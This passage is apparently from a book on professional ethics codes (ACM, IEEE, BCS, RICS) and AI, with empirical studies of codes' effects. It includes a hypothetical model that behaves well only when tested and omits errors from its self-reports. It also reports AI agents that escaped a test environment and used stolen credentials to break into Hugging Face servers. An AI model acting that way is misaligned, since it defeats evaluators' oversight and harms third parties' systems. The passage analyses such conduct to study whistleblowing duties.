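The first full edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* came out in 2019 after three years' work and ran to 294 pages, according to Tech Monitor. It had no chapter on AGI or superintelligence. In the acknowledgements, the programme's leaders explained that they had left out that chapter and two others, on autonomous weapons and extended reality (formerly mixed reality), "for timing reasons". IEEE might publish the three chapters elsewhere once they had passed review. Of the four subjects that IEEE had labelled as future concerns, only emotional computing made it into the 2019 edition.

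The official reason is believable because IEEE had planned for members to vote on every recommendation, and people probably take longest to agree about the most contested subjects. There is no evidence that anyone suppressed the chapter. But IEEE's most polished version lacked the draft's advice on shutdown, review boards and speaking out about AGI. The closest remaining recommendation was that governments and industry should identify decisions that nobody should ever delegate to a machine.

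The omission also mattered for IEEE's later work. In a submission to the United Nations written for The Millennium Project, a think tank, a member of an IEEE working group on AI governance observed that the standards emerging from IEEE and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covered only narrow AI, meaning systems built for limited tasks.

### IEEE 7000, step by step

The Global Initiative also led to a series of technical standards. By the end of 2017 IEEE had eleven projects under way, numbered P7000 to P7010, on subjects such as transparency, privacy, algorithmic bias and the treatment of children's data. P7009, on designing autonomous systems that fail safely, was the closest to the AGI chapter. The first in the series, IEEE 7000, came out in September 2021 and covers ethical concerns in the design of any system.

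In 2019 a doctor in California appeared on a robot's video screen to tell a hospital patient, Ernest Quintana, that he was dying, and his family was appalled. *Incorporating Ethical Considerations into the Design Process*, published in *In Compliance*, uses the case to argue for the approach behind the IEEE 7000 standard. A team following the standard to design such a robot would go through five processes.

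1. Describe the system and its setting. The team writes a "concept of operations" that explains how people will use the robot and whom it will affect, including patients and relatives as well as doctors.

2. Find out which values are at stake and rank them. The team asks the people affected, or their representatives, about possible benefits and harms, about how the system might change people's character, and about the duties it touches. Relatives might say that a dying man should hear the news from someone in the room.

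3. Turn the values into requirements. "Dignity" is too vague to build, so the team might require that families can choose how the hospital delivers serious news.

4. Design for the risks. The team works out what could defeat each requirement and chooses a remedy. In Compliance suggests an alert that tells the family when a robot is approaching the room, so that they can object.

5. Keep the reasoning open. Throughout the project, the team explains its decisions to the people affected and keeps records that connect each feature of the design to the value behind it.

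An engineer arguing with a manager could use these records to show that the company had identified a problem and then ignored it. However, IEEE 7000 sets out a procedure without requiring a minimum level of safety. The company manages the consultation and approves the ranking, so it could complete every step and still sell something dangerous.

Nobody has to follow the standard unless a contract requires it, and it has no equivalent of the state inspectors who enforced the boiler code. IEEE's press release, *IEEE Launches New Standard to Address Ethical Concerns During Systems Design* (Business Wire, 2021), recommended it to organisations that wanted to apply broader ethical criteria, reduce risk and strengthen relationships with customers. ISO adopted the text as an international standard in November 2022 (ISO, 2022), which may make it easier for buyers to demand.

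Most of the published evidence on the use of IEEE 7000 consists of case studies. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) reported that organisations had tested the method in several case studies. Spiekermann helped lead the writing of the standard, so she is not an independent judge. Case studies can show that a team can carry out the steps and finds them useful. To learn whether the resulting products are safer, researchers would have to compare them with similar products that other teams designed without the standard.

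### What IEEE CertifAIEd certifies

IEEE also sells CertifAIEd certification for products and people. Assessors judge a product on transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. Much like an IEEE 7000 team, they start with a concept of operations and a discussion of values, then evaluate a written "case for ethics". According to IEEE, Vienna was the first city to earn the mark. Its deputy director general, Peter Weinelt, explained the city's decision by citing data security and data protection.

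Individuals qualify for the professional certificate through training that typically takes three months and costs €1,083. They need at least a year's experience of using AI at work, and the certificate lasts three years. It shows that the holder can apply IEEE's ethics framework, which is useful to know about someone who buys or manages AI systems, but not that she can tell whether a powerful model is safe.

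In 2026 IEEE offered licences to assessors and a public register of products, and companies paid an annual fee to have their products on the register. This arrangement is common in certification, but it gives assessors a reason to please their customers.

IEEE promotes CertifAIEd as a "global mark of ethical and trustworthy AI" and tells companies that the mark can protect their reputation. A customer could reasonably take "trustworthy" to include safety, although the four criteria do not cover whether a system fails safely or accepts shutdown. ACM had refused to support licences for software engineers because it thought people would trust them too much. IEEE took that risk with its voluntary mark, but reduced it by publishing the criteria.

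### An estimate and a set of precautions

AAAI's panel wanted to tell the public how likely the extreme scenario was, which required experts to agree on a forecast, and they did not fully agree. IEEE's committee avoided that difficulty by telling developers what to do in case the scenario happened. A laboratory can sensibly prepare to shut down a system that behaves unexpectedly whether its staff expect superintelligence in ten years or two hundred.

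IEEE could also publish the chapter easily because doing so did not mean endorsing it. The 2017 draft carried a notice that it was neither a code of conduct nor an IEEE policy. ACM had a similar arrangement with the RISKS Forum, but RISKS kept publishing, while IEEE's chapter was missing from the next edition and IEEE did not have to reverse any position. An AI researcher who wanted to criticise her laboratory in 2019 and cite IEEE's advice on retribution would have had only an old draft, and her employer could truthfully say that it had never been IEEE's view.

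## The codes now in force, 2018 to 2026

An AI researcher who wants to cite something her professional body endorses has to use its code of conduct. ACM's Council adopted its current code on 22 June 2018. IEEE's current wording dates from 2020, and BCS's trustees approved version 8 of their code on 8 June 2022. BCS's website carried the same clauses in September 2026.

None of the three bodies wrote its code mainly for AI. ACM's code has a sentence on machine learning, and IEEE asks members to help the public understand "intelligent systems". The BCS code does not mention AI.

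### The three codes compared

The ACM (2018) and BCS (2022) codes give members some guidance on all six subjects in the table. The IEEE code, a list of ten short promises, leaves out confidentiality to the employer.

| | ACM (2018) | IEEE (2020) | BCS (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety | The public good is "the paramount consideration"; members should avoid harm | Members "hold paramount" the public's safety, health and welfare | Members have "due regard" for public health, privacy, security and wellbeing |
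| Evaluating risk | Thorough evaluations, with "extraordinary care" over machine learning | Honest and realistic claims, based on the available data | Peer review "where appropriate" on first-of-a-kind projects |
| Disclosing danger | Report signs of risk; if leaders do nothing, whistle-blowing "may be necessary" | Promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public or the environment | Tell the employer about likely risks; support colleagues who blow the whistle in good faith |
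| Confidentiality to the employer | Keep confidences, except for evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's rules or the code | No clause | Keep confidences unless the employer agrees to disclosure or the law requires it |
| Refusing work | A member's ethical judgement is the "final guide" | Take on only work one is qualified for, or disclose one's limitations first | Decline work outside one's competence |
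| Sanctions | "Remedial action" under a separate enforcement policy | Censure, suspension or expulsion | Penalties up to expulsion |

American engineering societies moved from giving public safety "due regard" to holding it "paramount" between the 1940s and the 1970s. IEEE has done the same, but not all computing bodies have. ACM uses "paramount" in its preamble, in guidance on weighing conflicting principles, but applies it to "the public good" and not specifically to safety. A manager who thinks a new model will speed up medical research could honestly say that the public good favours an early release, and an engineer who thinks the model is dangerous could cite the same sentence to oppose it.

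The BCS code still requires only that members have due regard for the public, and a member can meet that requirement and still do what the employer wants. The *Bye-laws of the British Computer Society* (2014) set a higher standard, requiring members to "at all times order their conduct to safeguard the public interest". A member who relied on that sentence would have a better case for speaking out than one who relied on the code, but few members are likely to have read the bye-laws.

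BCS may have to change the words "due regard" in its code. It has set up a working group to review the code and the disciplinary rules for three months each year, partly to keep the code in line with the Engineering Council's Statement of Ethical Principles. The Engineering Council, which regulates the engineering profession in the United Kingdom, asks engineers to hold other people's health and safety "paramount", a stronger duty than "due regard", and to draw attention to hazards.

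The codes also differ in how firmly they bind people. ACM introduces its principles with "A computing professional should" and describes its code as designed to "inspire and guide". The code is meant for everyone who uses computing in an influential way, including non-members. BCS uses "shall" and addresses only its members. This makes BCS's rules easier to enforce and makes it more important that they are the right rules.

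The BCS code is also limited to individuals' conduct, "not the nature of the business or ethics" of their employers. A complaint to BCS can therefore concern what an engineer did on a project, but not whether her company should have started it. ACM does tell leaders to run their organisations by its principles, and it calls a process that deliberately or negligently breaks them "ethically unacceptable". But it can discipline only leaders who are members, not their companies.

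### Machine learning in the ACM code

ACM first asked members in 1992 to evaluate computer systems thoroughly, including their possible risks. It kept that rule in 2018 as principle 2.5 and added that members should take "extraordinary care" to identify and mitigate risks in machine learning systems.

These systems learn their behaviour from data, whereas in older software a programmer writes the rules. A reviewer who suspects that an ordinary program miscalculates drug doses can look for the faulty line and correct it, but a trained model usually has no such line. The model may also do well on test cases and badly on patients who differ from those in its training data. The professional code's revisers had noticed growing concern about algorithms produced by training.

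Principle 2.5 also covers systems whose future risks nobody can reliably predict. Developers should reassess the risks of such a system frequently as it evolves in use, or not deploy it. Members must also report to "appropriate parties" anything that might lead to major risk, and the ACM code rarely uses the word "must".

This rule is quite demanding for a large AI model, because its developers usually cannot list in advance everything it will do. A company that tested such a model carefully before release and then stopped testing would be breaking the principle. The rule is close to what Parnas argued about missile defence in 1985, that people should not rely on a system when they have no good grounds for trusting it. But Parnas wanted such a system abandoned, whereas ACM would let developers go ahead if they keep checking. ACM's approach makes sense when failures are small enough to learn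 from, but much less sense if the first serious failure could be a catastrophe, because reassessment would then come too late.

Principle 2.5 is also vaguer than a technical standard. ACM does not specify what "frequent" means, what counts as extraordinary care, or who the appropriate parties are, so two honest reviewers could easily disagree about whether an AI company had met the principle. The boiler code, by contrast, gave the pressure a boiler of a given design could hold, so an inspector could tell whether a manufacturer had broken the code.

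Another weakness is that the rule depends on deployment, and ACM has not settled in the code whether a company's internal use of a model before selling it counts. An engineer could argue that it does, since the model is already in use.

Under Principle 3.7, which was new in 2018, leaders should take special care of systems that have become part of society's infrastructure, such as those people depend on in commerce, travel, government, health care or education. ACM counts as a leader anyone with influence, teaching duties or managerial duties in an organisation. Help Net Security's *Capturing the conscience of the computing profession* presented the principle as one of the responsibilities ACM had added for leaders because computing had become so common.

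Principle 3.7 deals with systems whose importance grows after their release. Suppose a company sells a chatbot as a writing aid, and doctors gradually start using it to summarise patients' records. The chatbot may not have changed, but a mistake can now injure someone. Under the principle, the company's leaders should monitor how people use the system, notice the change and accept that their responsibilities have grown. They also need policies for fair access to the system. If suitable standards of care do not yet exist, computing professionals must ensure that they are written.

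That last duty is a good description of what ASME did for boilers. But ACM gives it to computing professionals in general, so no particular member breaks it when nobody writes the standard.

Both changes came out of a revision that ACM began after members had sent its ethics committee many questions about AI, machine learning and robotics. Don Gotterbarn, who had led the work on the 1999 code for software engineers, chaired the task force. Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* reports him saying that ACM was trying to keep up with fields such as cybersecurity and AI and had not started the work because of any particular scandal. He hoped that programmers and company leaders would come to think routinely about the effects of new technology. Researchers have since run experiments to test whether codes have that kind of influence.

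The task force took comments on several drafts. By December 2017, ACM was marking up a detailed draft in which commitment to ethical conduct was "required of every ACM member" (ACM, 2017). The adopted code has the same sentence.

In her letter introducing the code, ACM's president, Cherri Pancake, called it both a contract among professionals and a public statement, and wrote that "Society needs to be assured that we are committed to ethical conduct". Scientific American's *Computer Programmers Get New Tech Ethics Code*, written from within the profession, similarly asked fellow members to "personally recommit" to serving society. So the 2018 code was meant both to impose duties on members and to reassure the public. The reassurance is justified only as far as members carry out those duties, and ACM had little means of finding out whether they did.

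### Complaints and penalties

BCS's bye-laws set out the core of its procedure. Anyone may complain about a member. A member who learns that another member has broken the code must notify BCS immediately, whereas ACM members only "should consider" reporting a breach. BCS's *Dealing with a breach of the code* gives its customer service address as the place to send the details.

A committee of the Trustee Board then investigates, hears the complaint and may impose a penalty. If the member does not accept the penalty, the committee must pass its recommendation to the full board or to a disciplinary committee. The member can also appeal.

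BCS must give a member at least 21 days' written notice of a hearing before it can expel her. She may bring a solicitor or barrister, call witnesses and cross-examine the other side's. Expulsion then needs the votes of two-thirds of the trustees at the meeting, or a decision by a committee the board has authorised. If she resigns, her membership continues until BCS has finished investigating.

This protects the accused well. It would also make a contested case about an AI system slow and expensive, since both sides would probably want lawyers and technical experts. BCS could not make the company hand over its test results or let its staff give evidence. If the company treated the results as confidential, the complaint might come down to one person's word against another's.

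IEEE changed its procedure for handling ethics violations on 1 April 2021. According to The Institute's *IEEE Revises Reporting Process for Professional Ethics Violations* (2021), its board amended the rules on reporting, mediation, judging, appeals and sanctions, and gave members a single place to report misconduct. The proposals came from a temporary committee on diversity, inclusion and professional ethics, so IEEE was probably at least as concerned with how members treat one another as with dangerous engineering.

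Under the rules for its reporting line, IEEE accepts complaints from anyone who has personal knowledge of facts they believe amount to a violation. The complaint can be about a member, a staff member, or an outsider dealing with IEEE. According to IEEE's *Member Conduct Committee*, the committee advises the board on ethics, recommends training and can start proceedings against a member.

In its separate Code of Conduct, IEEE also has members promise not to retaliate against anyone who reports a violation of the Code of Ethics. A manager who is an IEEE member breaks this promise if he punishes an engineer for making such a report. IEEE could censure or expel the manager, but it cannot give a fired engineer her job back.

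ACM sets out its procedure and penalties in an enforcement policy outside the code. In the 1992 code, ACM warned that gross misconduct could end a person's membership. A draft of the new code kept a similar warning, but the adopted version mentions only "remedial action".

Outsiders cannot easily learn how often any of this happens. BCS's disciplinary bye-laws do not require it to publish its decisions. According to Unger, IEEE disciplined one member in the 18 years after 1978. If ACM, IEEE or BCS has ever disciplined a member over the safety of an AI system, the case is not widely known. The case studies in the ACM booklet are openly fictional. They are useful for teaching but do not show what ACM would punish. In one, a security team releases a worm to destroy the servers of a company that hosts criminals. In another, a medical researcher finds a bug in a tool for linking anonymous records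 and suggests publishing its source code, which might help outsiders work out who the patients are.

The Post Office scandal is the best-known recent case in which BCS has discussed discipline. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches, relying on evidence from a faulty accounting system called Horizon. In comments reported by Business Biscuit, a business news site, BCS promised "immediate disciplinary action" if the investigations found that any member had broken its code, but said such action would not stop the person from practising. Even in a scandal on that scale, BCS planned to wait for a public inquiry to establish the facts, as the Hydrolevel case suggests a society usually has to.

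### A model that hides its failures

Suppose an engineer at an AI company is testing a model before its release. She notices that it makes dangerous mistakes in ordinary use but behaves well when the questions look like a test. It also leaves some errors out of its reports on its own work. The company's test results therefore make the model look safer than it is. She reports this to her manager, who thanks her, says the company will deal with it after the launch, and tells her not to discuss it with anyone outside the company. An independent evaluator is due to examine the model the following week.

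The ACM code required her to report the problem. It also gives her good arguments against the launch. If a model hides its failures, nobody can reliably predict its risks from the tests, so under principle 2.5 the company should keep reassessing it or not deploy it. Repeating the same tests would be pointless, because the model behaves well on them. Under principle 2.9, if harm is predictable or unavoidable, the best option may be not to implement a system. She may also refuse to work on the launch, since ACM leaves that decision to her own ethical judgement.

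The code is less clear about whether she may tell the evaluator. Under principle 1.3, she should be open about a system's limitations and possible problems with "the appropriate parties", who surely include someone whose job is to assess the model. But under principle 2.3, she must follow her employer's policies unless she has a compelling ethical reason to break them. She should consider challenging the instruction internally before disobeying it, and must accept responsibility if she disobeys.

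ACM's exception to confidentiality is also narrower than it seems. It applies when the confidential information is evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's rules or the code. A dangerous fault in a model is not in itself a violation. The exception becomes much easier to use once the company tells the evaluator that the model passed its tests, because a deliberately misleading claim does break the code. Awkwardly, she would have the clearest permission to speak only after someone had been misled. She could argue that an order to hide the fault from the evaluator is already a violation. She would probably be right, but she would be relying on her own reading of the code.

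Even then, ACM would let her disclose the information only to "appropriate authorities". A regulator would qualify and the evaluator probably would, but a journalist probably would not, although ACM accepts that whistle-blowing may be necessary when leaders fail to act. If she wanted to copy the test records as proof, she would also have to consider principle 2.8, which forbids unauthorised access to data unless there is a "compelling belief" that it serves the public good.

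IEEE's rule is much shorter. A member must promptly disclose factors that might endanger the public, even if the danger is not certain. The rule has no exception for trade secrets and does not tell her to go through internal channels first. Read literally, this requires more of her than the ACM code does. But IEEE does not specify whom she should tell, so she could argue that telling her manager was enough. The American electrical engineers' code of 1912 had much the same gap.

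If her manager is also an IEEE member, he has agreed to support colleagues in following the code and to put public safety first. She could file a complaint about him with IEEE, though she might have to reveal confidential information to prove it.

BCS is the strictest of the three about confidentiality. A BCS member in her position must point out the likely risks and consequences of her manager's decision, which she has done. She must not misrepresent the model's performance, so she has to refuse if he asks her to sign a report that it passed. This duty protects safety, and she might suffer for fulfilling it. She also must not withhold information about the model's performance "unless lawfully bound by a duty of confidentiality", but her contract almost certainly contains one. Another clause forbids her to disclose confidential information unless her employer agrees or legislation requires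 it.

British law gives her more freedom to disclose than the BCS code does. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who report certain dangers through the right channels, and it voids contract terms that would prevent a protected disclosure. So she may not be "lawfully bound" to silence. But the Act only permits her to disclose, and BCS's exception is for disclosures that legislation requires. On a literal reading, a member could make a disclosure that the Act protects and still break the BCS code.

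Her colleagues who belong to BCS would have to support anyone who raises a concern about danger in good faith, but they would also have to notify BCS immediately if another member broke the code, and her disclosure may have been a breach. A BCS committee seems very unlikely to expel her, given the duty in the bye-laws to safeguard the public interest. But an engineer deciding whether to risk her job wants to know this beforehand, and BCS could fix the problem by changing "required" to "required or protected".

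None of the codes contains a promise to pay her legal costs or find her another job. BCS tells members to seek advice when in doubt, and expects leaders to try to ensure that nobody suffers for raising concerns. ACM's ethics committee answers members' questions and runs an "Ask an Ethicist" blog, which would help her think the problem through but not cope with being dismissed. IEEE has a stronger basis for helping her. A copy of the policy manual published by its European, Middle Eastern and African region lists sections on "Ethical Support" and on when IEEE may file amicus briefs. IEEE provided both kinds of help in the 1970s, but it is uncertain how much ethical support an engineer could get now, given the bar on support that a critic complained of in 2015.

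### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, raised some of these questions in October 2026. It began in July, when OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. To get information they needed for a task, the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

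On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press story, carried by ABC News as *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), gives both sides. OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust", said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what the information was.

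Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was dismissed because of the way he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the three researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

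In their letter, the researchers also said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had made other staff less willing to disagree openly about safety. They urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in, and to preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) covered the company's response to the claim that safety staff would now be afraid to raise concerns.

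The public evidence is not enough to show who is right. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) describes two directly conflicting accounts, and the documents that could resolve the conflict belong to OpenAI. Companies have legitimate secrets, including security weaknesses that an attacker could use, and a sincere safety researcher can still be careless with them. But a company that wanted to get rid of critics without admitting it would probably choose a reason like this one, because outsiders cannot check it.

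The three codes would not settle the case either. Under ACM's code, METR was almost certainly an appropriate party to receive information about the incident, because OpenAI had asked it to investigate. But members must also respect their employer's policies, so the outcome would depend on what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. Under BCS's code, it would depend on what OpenAI's permission to talk to METR covered. IEEE's code has no confidentiality clause, so members could defend themselves by citing the duty to disclose danger. A committee at any of the three bodies would need to see the messages before it could judge.

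The Associated Press report does not mention a professional body, and neither side's case in it relies on a professional code. In the BART dispute, by contrast, the engineers turned to a professional society, and IEEE eventually filed a brief. The BART engineers had also bypassed their managers and gone to a board member, whereas Korbak was speaking to an organisation that OpenAI had invited in.

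A professional body could help in such a dispute without deciding who was telling the truth. In its BART brief, IEEE argued only for a general rule, and any of the three bodies could do the same for outside evaluation. ACM, for example, could announce that it regards an independent evaluator as an "appropriate authority", so that members may report dangerous faults to the evaluator even when a manager objects. Companies could still protect security details, and the announcement would remove one of the worst ambiguities in principle 1.7. Some large employers would dislike the change, which suggests it would have some value.

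### The surveyors' rules on AI

Other professions have begun to write AI into their rules. Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers overhauled its code in April 2026, and ICE (2026) lists the rise of AI among the challenges that the new rules reflect. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), whose members value property, inspect buildings and manage construction costs, has gone into much more detail. Its standard on the responsible use of AI, published in September 2025, took effect on 9 March 2026.

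The standard applies to RICS members and RICS-regulated firms worldwide when the output of an AI system materially affects a surveying service. It covers a surveyor who uses AI to estimate the value of a house, for example, but most of it does not apply to one who uses AI only to correct the grammar of an email.

Most of the standard sets out what surveyors and firms must do. Surveyors must understand the basics of how AI systems work and fail, including the risks of bias and false output. Before adopting a system, a firm must consider in writing whether AI is suitable for the job and question the supplier. It must keep a register of the systems it uses and a separate risk register, which it must review at least every quarter. It must also protect confidential data that staff might otherwise paste into a chatbot.

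A surveyor has to judge whether the system's answer is reliable enough for its purpose and record the reasons. A firm that produces too many outputs to check individually can check samples. The firm must tell clients in writing, before the work starts, when and why it will use AI. Firms that develop their own systems have further duties.

For example, an AI tool might overvalue a flat because it confused two streets, leading the buyer to borrow too much. After a complaint, RICS can ask the firm for its register, its enquiries to the supplier and the surveyor's written reasons for relying on the figure. If the firm has none of them, it has broken the standard even if no one can show why the tool failed. An investigator applying ACM's "extraordinary care" would have nothing as definite to ask for.

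RICS enforces its standards through its own disciplinary system and can fine, reprimand or expel members, as well as act against firms. Like BCS, it has a Royal Charter but no general power to stop people from working in its field. But mortgage lenders in the United Kingdom commonly insist on a valuation by an RICS member, so expulsion can end a valuer's career. Courts may also consider a professional standard when they decide whether a surveyor was negligent. A software engineer whom BCS expels faces neither problem unless her employer requires membership.

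Surveyors were in some ways easier to regulate than AI engineers. They use AI to produce a valuation or report for an identifiable client, who can complain when it is wrong, and most of the property trade already relies on the RICS title. An AI company's product may affect millions of people who have no contract with the engineer who tested it. RICS also had to decide only whether a surveyor had good reason to rely on a model's answer, not whether the model was safe to build.

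Still, computing's professional bodies could copy parts of the method. BCS could require any member who evaluates an AI system to keep a dated record of the failures she found, whom she told and what they decided. The engineer in the example would then have a document that her manager knew existed, and an institute investigating later would not have to rely on anyone's memory. Keeping the record would take the member a little time, and it might do her employer considerable harm if the employer had ignored her.

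## Tests of whether codes change members' views and conduct, 2018 to 2026

ACM adopted the current version of its code, which it describes as a basis for ethical decisions, in 2018. That year, three researchers at North Carolina State University tested whether reading the code changed what developers said they would do, and detected no effect.

### The 2018 experiment

In pilot interviews for *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018), people struggled to recall ethical decisions of their own or were reluctant to discuss them. The researchers therefore wrote scenarios based on posts on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and borrowed others from a 1998 study of business students. The final 11 covered subjects such as collecting users' data, being honest with customers and reporting a problem.

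The study recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course, who earned extra credit, and paid a survey company to find 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. A randomly chosen 78 read that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. The other 90 read only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then read several scenarios and, for each, chose one of two actions or answered that they were unsure.

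The two groups' answers did not differ statistically significantly on any scenario, among either students or professionals. The result was the same after the researchers excluded students whose website activity showed they had barely looked at the code.

This result is weaker evidence against codes than it sounds. The comparison group had also just read about ethical standards, so the experiment measured only what the ACM code adds to a general reminder. In the scenario on reporting a problem, 74 percent of those who saw the code chose the more popular answer, against 62 percent of the others. That gap may be chance, but with 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of more than about 25 percentage points, and would probably have missed a real effect half that size. In another scenario, 147 of the 168 participants said they would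 stay late at the office instead of taking company data home, which left little room for a code to improve their answers.

One scenario did leave room for the code to change people's answers. It resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only when it detected an official test. The published counts imply that 42 of the 105 professionals were willing to write such software, and half of those 42 had seen the ACM code. An engineer who finds that an AI model behaves well only under test, as in the example in the previous section, may therefore have colleagues who would not object.

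Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when the researchers asked whether they recognised any news stories, and none of them had agreed to write the software. The other students were significantly more likely to agree. McNamara and colleagues suggested that showing developers how their decisions resemble famous scandals might work better than a code. However, the researchers did not randomly choose which students knew about the scandal, and those who follow such news may already have cared more about ethics.

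The experiment also measured what people said they would do after one short exposure to the code. Participants faced no penalty for ignoring it and no risk to their jobs for following it. Only 63 of the 168 participants knew beforehand that ACM had a code, whereas ACM members accept it when they join, so the result is a poor guide to how members behave.

Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the three researchers, still called it "admirable" that ACM maintained a code, according to NC State (2018), and asked what else the profession could do. Some later writers have been less careful, and *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses the experiment to support the idea that ethical guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions. But McNamara and colleagues had listed six earlier studies, mostly in business, in which people with a code made fewer unethical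 decisions, and two that found no effect.

### Reminders and technical guidance

In *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues measured engineers' work instead of their intentions. They asked about 400 machine learning engineers to predict people's maths test scores from details on a job application. Most of the engineers were on a university training course where the task counted towards their grade, and the rest were freelancers.

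The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. One group received sound training data. The other three received data that did not fairly represent the population, a common problem in practice. Of these three, one received no help, one read a plain reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one read the reminder and a short, jargon-free guide to correcting the flaw.

Better data reduced bias the most. The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by reducing random error rather than bias. Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most did not follow it and produced worse algorithms than engineers who had read only the reminder.

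ACM's instruction to take "extraordinary care" over machine learning is much more like the reminder than the guide. If the result carries over, such an instruction may improve engineers' work in general without fixing the particular danger ACM had in mind. Adding technical detail might not help either unless someone makes sure that engineers understand it. But the experiment covered only one kind of fault, and no manager was pressing the engineers to overlook it.

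According to *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), which summarises earlier research, many AI workers say they know principles such as fairness and accountability but struggle to apply them, partly because the guidance is vague and their employers' incentives conflict with it. It also cites a survey of AI engineers and lawmakers in 20 countries, in which few practitioners had any formal education in ethics. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) cites another survey, by Evans and Maris, whose respondents had particular difficulty turning ethical requirements into design decisions.

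### Company policies

Employers can write codes too, and they control pay and promotion. In 1996 Donald McCabe, Linda Treviño and Kenneth Butterfield published a survey of college graduates working in business. Those whose companies had a code admitted to less misconduct, especially if the company had put more effort into implementing it.

In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in AI. They surveyed 303 people in product roles, recruited through the paid research site Prolific, and interviewed 25 product managers, who decide what a software team builds and when it is ready. The survey asked about eight practices, including bias testing, audits and protecting private data. Respondents were more likely to report each practice if their company had a policy on generative AI.

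The largest difference was in adversarial testing, where people try to make a system misbehave. The odds that a respondent had done it were 14 times as high with a policy. An increase in odds of that size would, for example, raise the share of people who had done something from 3 percent to about 30 percent. Written principles and committed leaders were also associated with more of every practice, but the differences were smaller.

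These figures do not prove that the policies caused the testing. A company that takes safety seriously will probably write a policy and pay for tests, and it might have paid for the tests without the policy. Only 14 percent of all respondents had done adversarial testing, and 77 percent said a lack of clarity about what responsibility meant was a problem for them or their team.

The interviews help explain why people inside a company may not act on good intentions. One product manager said that promotions depended on shipping products, so anyone who delayed a launch suffered for it. Another trusted that colleagues had already approved the AI tools he used. *It's about power*, an earlier study by David Widder and colleagues, drew on 115 survey responses and 21 interviews and found that software engineers saw product managers as the people they had to convince. But the managers Smith and colleagues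 interviewed mostly saw themselves as upholding standards that their leaders had set. An engineer can follow the ACM code by raising a problem with her manager and still find that nobody thinks it is their job to act.

Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, surveyed 217 software workers through Prolific in August 2024 and January 2025. Of the 181 who answered a question about whether their employer had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical, 68 (38 percent) said it had. About 45 percent of all respondents said their employer had definitely discussed ethics when they started the job.

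Among respondents who thought their employer's software raised ethical issues, 61 percent felt that the company valued their opinions on those issues, and a quarter said they could rarely or never intervene. Women and Black respondents reported more discussion of ethics when they started, and felt more valued. Differences between countries or employers could explain both results, since about 28 percent of the sample were Black women from the Global South and a similar share were white men from the Global North. The results therefore may not show that early training helps.

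Researchers in Oslo surveyed 421 developers and found that over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Most said they would ignore the problem if their work put them in a compromising position, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). The British think tank Doteveryone (2019) argued from its own research that technology workers needed ways to raise concerns more than they needed further voluntary codes.

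### What BCS members report

BCS sent an online questionnaire about ethics to all its members in the United Kingdom, and 1,304 completed it between 10 and 29 August 2023, according to BCS's *PM should make ethics a priority at AI safety summit* (2023). They made up about 2 percent of its total membership, which includes members abroad.

Nineteen percent of respondents had faced an ethical challenge at work in the past year, 69 percent had not and 12 percent were unsure. BCS wrote that "about a third" of members faced such challenges each year, a figure it can reach only by including those who were unsure. The questionnaire covered technology in general, so the 19 percent is not a measure of problems with AI.

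The survey asked members how their organisation had supported them in raising the issue, but did not directly measure whether they felt able to speak up. Of those who answered, 41 percent had received no support and 35 percent only informal support, such as a talk with a manager. Among those without support, 13 percent had faced threats of dismissal or disciplinary action, or had left their jobs. One member wrote that managers had issued a reprimand for raising the issue and "threatened my job if I did it again".

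That 13 percent probably represents few people, about 13 if only members who had faced a challenge answered the question. Their accounts still matter because they describe the risks members take in following the codes. BCS responded by calling for supported whistleblowing routes and professional registration. Its figures support the whistleblowing proposal better, since the members in trouble had needed help against an employer and already belonged to a professional body.

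BCS also runs a yearly survey, mostly about skills and resources, which 1,061 members answered in November 2024. BCS promoted it by email, in a weekly newsletter and through the chairs of its member groups, methods that reach the most active members most easily.

In September 2026 BCS's deputy president, Emma Logan, presented a new survey on AI skills and adoption at a conference in Edinburgh. Four in five members wanted some form of recognised ethical training or certification in AI, and 35 percent rated AI as the biggest skills gap, according to O'Sullivan's report of the speech, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (2026). The report does not include the sample size or recruitment method.

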